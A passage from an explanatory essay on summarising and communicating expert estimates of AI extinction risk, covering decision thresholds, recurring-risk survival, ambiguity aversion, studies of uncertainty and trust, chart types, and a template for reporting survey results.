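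Research can also save the cost of unnecessary protection. For the panel of ten, the mean estimate justified paying 60 units for a safeguard against a loss of 1,000. If each expert is equally likely to be right, finding out which one is would lower the expected cost from 60 to 27.6, because seven of the ten estimates are too low to justify the safeguard. This reasoning underlies the advice that funders should try to find out whether they live in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

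These calculations assume that the disagreement between experts reflects something research can discover before the decision is due. That assumption fails for differences that come from the answer format or from general optimism, and it may fail for disagreements about AI itself if they take too long to resolve. One of the best cruxes in the 2023 collaboration would have closed only a small part of the gap by 2030. Evidence that weak will change a decision only if the mean is already close to the break-even point.

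### Rules with a threshold

Governments and companies often write rules that require action once a risk passes some limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for measures such as pausing deployment, but define most of them qualitatively, for example as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon. One proposal the paper reviews would use probabilities to trigger pauses or audits.

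A rule of that kind has to specify which feature of the distribution it applies to. The table compares three possible rules.

| Pause if | Risk known to be 10% | Risk of 91% (probability 0.1) or 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The mean risk is above 5% | Pause | Pause |
| The risk is more likely than not to be above 5% | Pause | Continue |
| There is at least a 5% chance that the risk is above 50% | Continue | Pause |

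The second rule allows a one-in-ten chance of near-certain disaster, and the third allows a known risk of 10%. A law that sets only "a limit of 5%" leaves regulators and companies to argue about which rule it means.

### Risks that recur every year

If a risk recurs, uncertainty about its size improves the odds of long-run survival. Suppose the same yearly risk applies every year and is equally likely to be m − d or m + d. The chance of surviving two years is

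½(1 − m + d)² + ½(1 − m − d)² = (1 − m)² + d²

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be m − d or m + d, and is the same every year, the chance of surviving two years is (1 − m)² + d². If the risk is known to be m, the chance is only (1 − m)². With m = 10% and d = 9 percentage points, the yearly risk is either 1% or 19%, and the chance of surviving two years is 81.8% instead of 81.0%. The difference grows much larger over longer periods.

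| Years | Survival if the yearly risk is known to be 10% | Survival if it is 1% or 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |

Nearly all of the 30% comes from the case in which the yearly risk is 1%. Survival is also evidence for that case, so ten safe years raise its probability from 50% to 88% and lower the mean risk for the next year from 10% to 3.1%.

An investment that costs 10 units now and pays 100 in fifty years if civilisation survives is worth making under the uncertain risk, where its expected payoff is 30, but not under the known risk, where it is 0.5.

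The advantage disappears if each year's risk is an independent draw, because one safe year is no evidence about the next. AI is probably in between. Its yearly risk may change as systems become more capable, so safe years with weaker systems are limited evidence about stronger ones.

### Ambiguity aversion and group decisions

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one with the same mean, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One simple model squares the expected loss in each case before averaging, so that the worst cases count for more. Someone who follows it would pay up to 10 units to avoid a known 10% risk of losing 100. For the risk of 91% or 1%, the limit is

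√(0.1 × 91² + 0.9 × 1²) = 28.8

This person would therefore buy the protection for 20 units that someone who looks only at the mean would refuse.

Ambiguity does not always affect the choice. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* gives the example of a drug with a 10% to 70% chance of improving someone's chronic pain. The patient may dislike such a wide range and still be certain they want the drug.

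Groups face a different problem because their members may disagree. Suppose ten people would share a loss of 100 units equally, and protection costs 5 units, or 0.5 each. If everyone puts the risk at 10%, each expects to lose 1 unit without protection, and all ten vote for it. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is still 10%, but the nine expect to lose only 0.1 units each and vote against protection.

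The result can change if members may pay different amounts. The nine would contribute up to 0.1 each and the tenth up to 9.1, for a total of 10, the mean expected loss. Bargaining can therefore follow the mean if the most worried members can pay, whereas a majority vote follows the median.

The group could also agree to buy protection only if a particular test reveals a high risk. The nine expect the test to find nothing, so they think the promise will cost them very little, while the tenth expects the promise to lead to protection. The deal is possible only if they agree in advance on what the test would prove.

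### Do ranges damage trust?

Publishers often worry that reporting the uncertainty in a number will reduce readers' trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. People read a short text that gave a number alone, with a range, or with a statement that it could be higher or lower. In one experiment, the number was a fall of 116,000 in UK unemployment, and the range was 17,000 to 215,000.

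The table gives the pooled effects from the online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the source. On the BBC website, a range made the unemployment rate seem slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but did not significantly affect trust. But in the experiment on the fall in unemployment, giving the range without the central figure did lower trust in the number, which is a reason to publish a summary number alongside the spread.

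Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 needed hospital care, with or without a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range around a forecast of deaths did not significantly lower trust in the number or the source.

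These results are encouraging, but the COVID-19 figures came from data and statistical models. The hospital range also spanned a factor of about three, while the middle half of the panel's answers spans a factor of 100.

A density of expert estimates shows disagreement, and readers seem to react to disagreement differently than to a numerical range. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They concluded that disagreement among experts never had positive effects on belief, credibility or intentions, while quantified ranges and probabilities never had negative ones. Their table includes an exception to each finding. Ranges lowered perceived expertise in research on chemical hazards, and disagreement improved the perceived state of scientific knowledge in a study of electromagnetic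 fields. The general pattern still suggests that a plot of conflicting estimates will reduce trust more than a range from a single source.

A reader who treated a median of 5% as a settled finding should trust it less after learning that the experts' estimates range from zero to near certainty.

### What readers see in a plot

People given only a range have to guess how the values are distributed within it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Dieckmann and colleagues in which most people assumed either that all values were equally likely or that the middle values were most likely. They made the same assumptions when the range was for a probability. For the panel of ten, whose answers run from 0.0001% to 90%, either assumption would put the centre near 45%, although eight experts answered 10% or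 less. When Dieckmann and colleagues added a graph showing the distribution clearly, readers' prior views had less influence on how they interpreted the range.

The type of graph matters too. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, showed 622 people the predicted scores of a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants estimated the chance that the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player. The table gives the average error in their estimates, in percentage points.

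| Display | Average error |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot (20 dots, each a 5% chance) | 8.6 |
| Density | 12.4 |
| Animation of possible outcomes | 14.0 |
| 95% interval | 14.8 |

People did not always make the best decisions with the display that was best for estimating. When the distributions were narrow, density plots without a marked mean led to some of the least biased decisions. Marking the mean usually made decisions slightly worse. Of the 442 people who gave a usable account of their method, 62% described comparing how far apart the distributions were without mentioning how wide they were. All the distributions were symmetric, so the task was easier than reading a skewed density plot of estimates of AI catastrophe.

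A plot with one dot per expert looks like a quantile dotplot but is easy to misread. *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), tested six ways of showing an inflation forecast on 300 members of the public and 75 experts. One was a plot with a dot for each of nine forecasters' predictions. The public saw hardly more uncertainty in it than in a single-number forecast. Neither display contained enough information to work out the probability that inflation would fall within a certain range, but more than three quarters of the public gave a specific probability anyway. With a fan chart, which shades the ranges that hold 70% and 90% of the probability, about half answered correctly.

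A plot of experts' p(doom) estimates has the same weakness as the dot plot, because it shows how much the experts disagree but not how uncertain each one is. The caption should explain this.

McMahon and colleagues also tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. Participants saw either a single-number forecast or a fan chart, made their own predictions, then learned the actual inflation rate. At first, those who saw a fan chart made two-year predictions that were 0.03 percentage points further from the central bank's forecast than those of the single-number group. After a large upward error that took inflation away from the longer-term forecast, their predictions were 0.25 points closer to it than the other group's. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial of vaccine announcements, likewise warns that unjustified certainty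 can help at first and do damage later. In AI surveys, this matters most for near-term questions, such as benchmark scores, because readers will see those forecasts fail.

### Climate assessments and AI surveys

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports uncertainty in a standard format. Its 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, a "likely" range (at least 66% probability) of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range (at least 90%) of 2°C to 5°C. The IPCC also states how much confidence it has in each range, so readers can judge the quality of the evidence separately from the width of the range.

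Readers do not always understand verbal probability phrases as intended. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* tested the IPCC's verbal scale and five other methods, and recommends printing the numerical probabilities next to the words. It also cites evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe, which is a good reason not to describe extinction as "unlikely" without a number.

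The IPCC's ranges are collective judgements, so they don't show how far individual authors disagreed. By contrast, AI Impacts' figures show how far its respondents disagreed about extinction, but not how unsure each one was. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These dates show a typical expert's uncertainty but not how far the experts disagreed, and the published medians for catastrophe show neither.

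Some results also can't be calculated unless each person's answers are linked. The median LEAP expert attributes 67% of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The institute calculated this share for each respondent before taking the median. In the rapid scenario, dividing the median for AI (10%) by the median for all causes (15%) also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

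European plant-health assessments come closer to complete reporting. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, on the plant disease caused by the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, gives seven experts' estimates of how far the insects that carry it spread locally. Their central estimates range from 400 to 1,500 metres. The report lists five values from each expert, the values the group agreed on (with a median of 800 metres), the fitted curve and the reasons for the judgement. Without the raw values, readers could not see that one expert's upper limit appears to be lower than that expert's upper quartile, which is probably a mistake.

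### A complete report

A survey of AI risk could publish all of this in a small space. The next table shows it for the panel of ten, using the same two groups as before.

| Item | Entry for the panel |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with no assumptions about policy |
| Individual answers | 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 90% |
| Answers of exactly 0% | None |
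| Median and quartiles | 2%, with quartiles of 0.1% and 10% |
| Mean | 14.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% |
| Share answering at least 1%, 10% and 50% | 60%, 30% and 10% |
| Group A, five experts | Median 0.1%, mean 2.1% |
| Group B, five experts | Median 5%, mean 25.8% |
| Range around each expert's own answer | Not collected |

A real report would also define extinction, show the answer format and any examples respondents saw, and state how many people declined to answer. It would explain how the organisers chose the experts and the weights, and give the main reasons for high and low answers. It should include a file of the individual answers, with names removed and each person's responses linked across questions, so that readers can apply a different summary, weighting or threshold.

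A report should plot the density in both percentages and log-odds, show the group components, and state the kernel and bandwidth. *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* recommends adding a descending cumulative curve. For a survey, the curve's height at each probability would be the share of respondents who gave a higher answer. The curve needs no bandwidth, and its heights are the same on both scales. If 5% of respondents answer 0%, it starts at 95%.

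Many readers will see only the sentence that a journalist copies. For this panel, that sentence could be "Six of the ten experts put the risk between 0.1% and 10%, and the median of all ten is 2%; the mean is 14%, mainly because one expert answered 90%."
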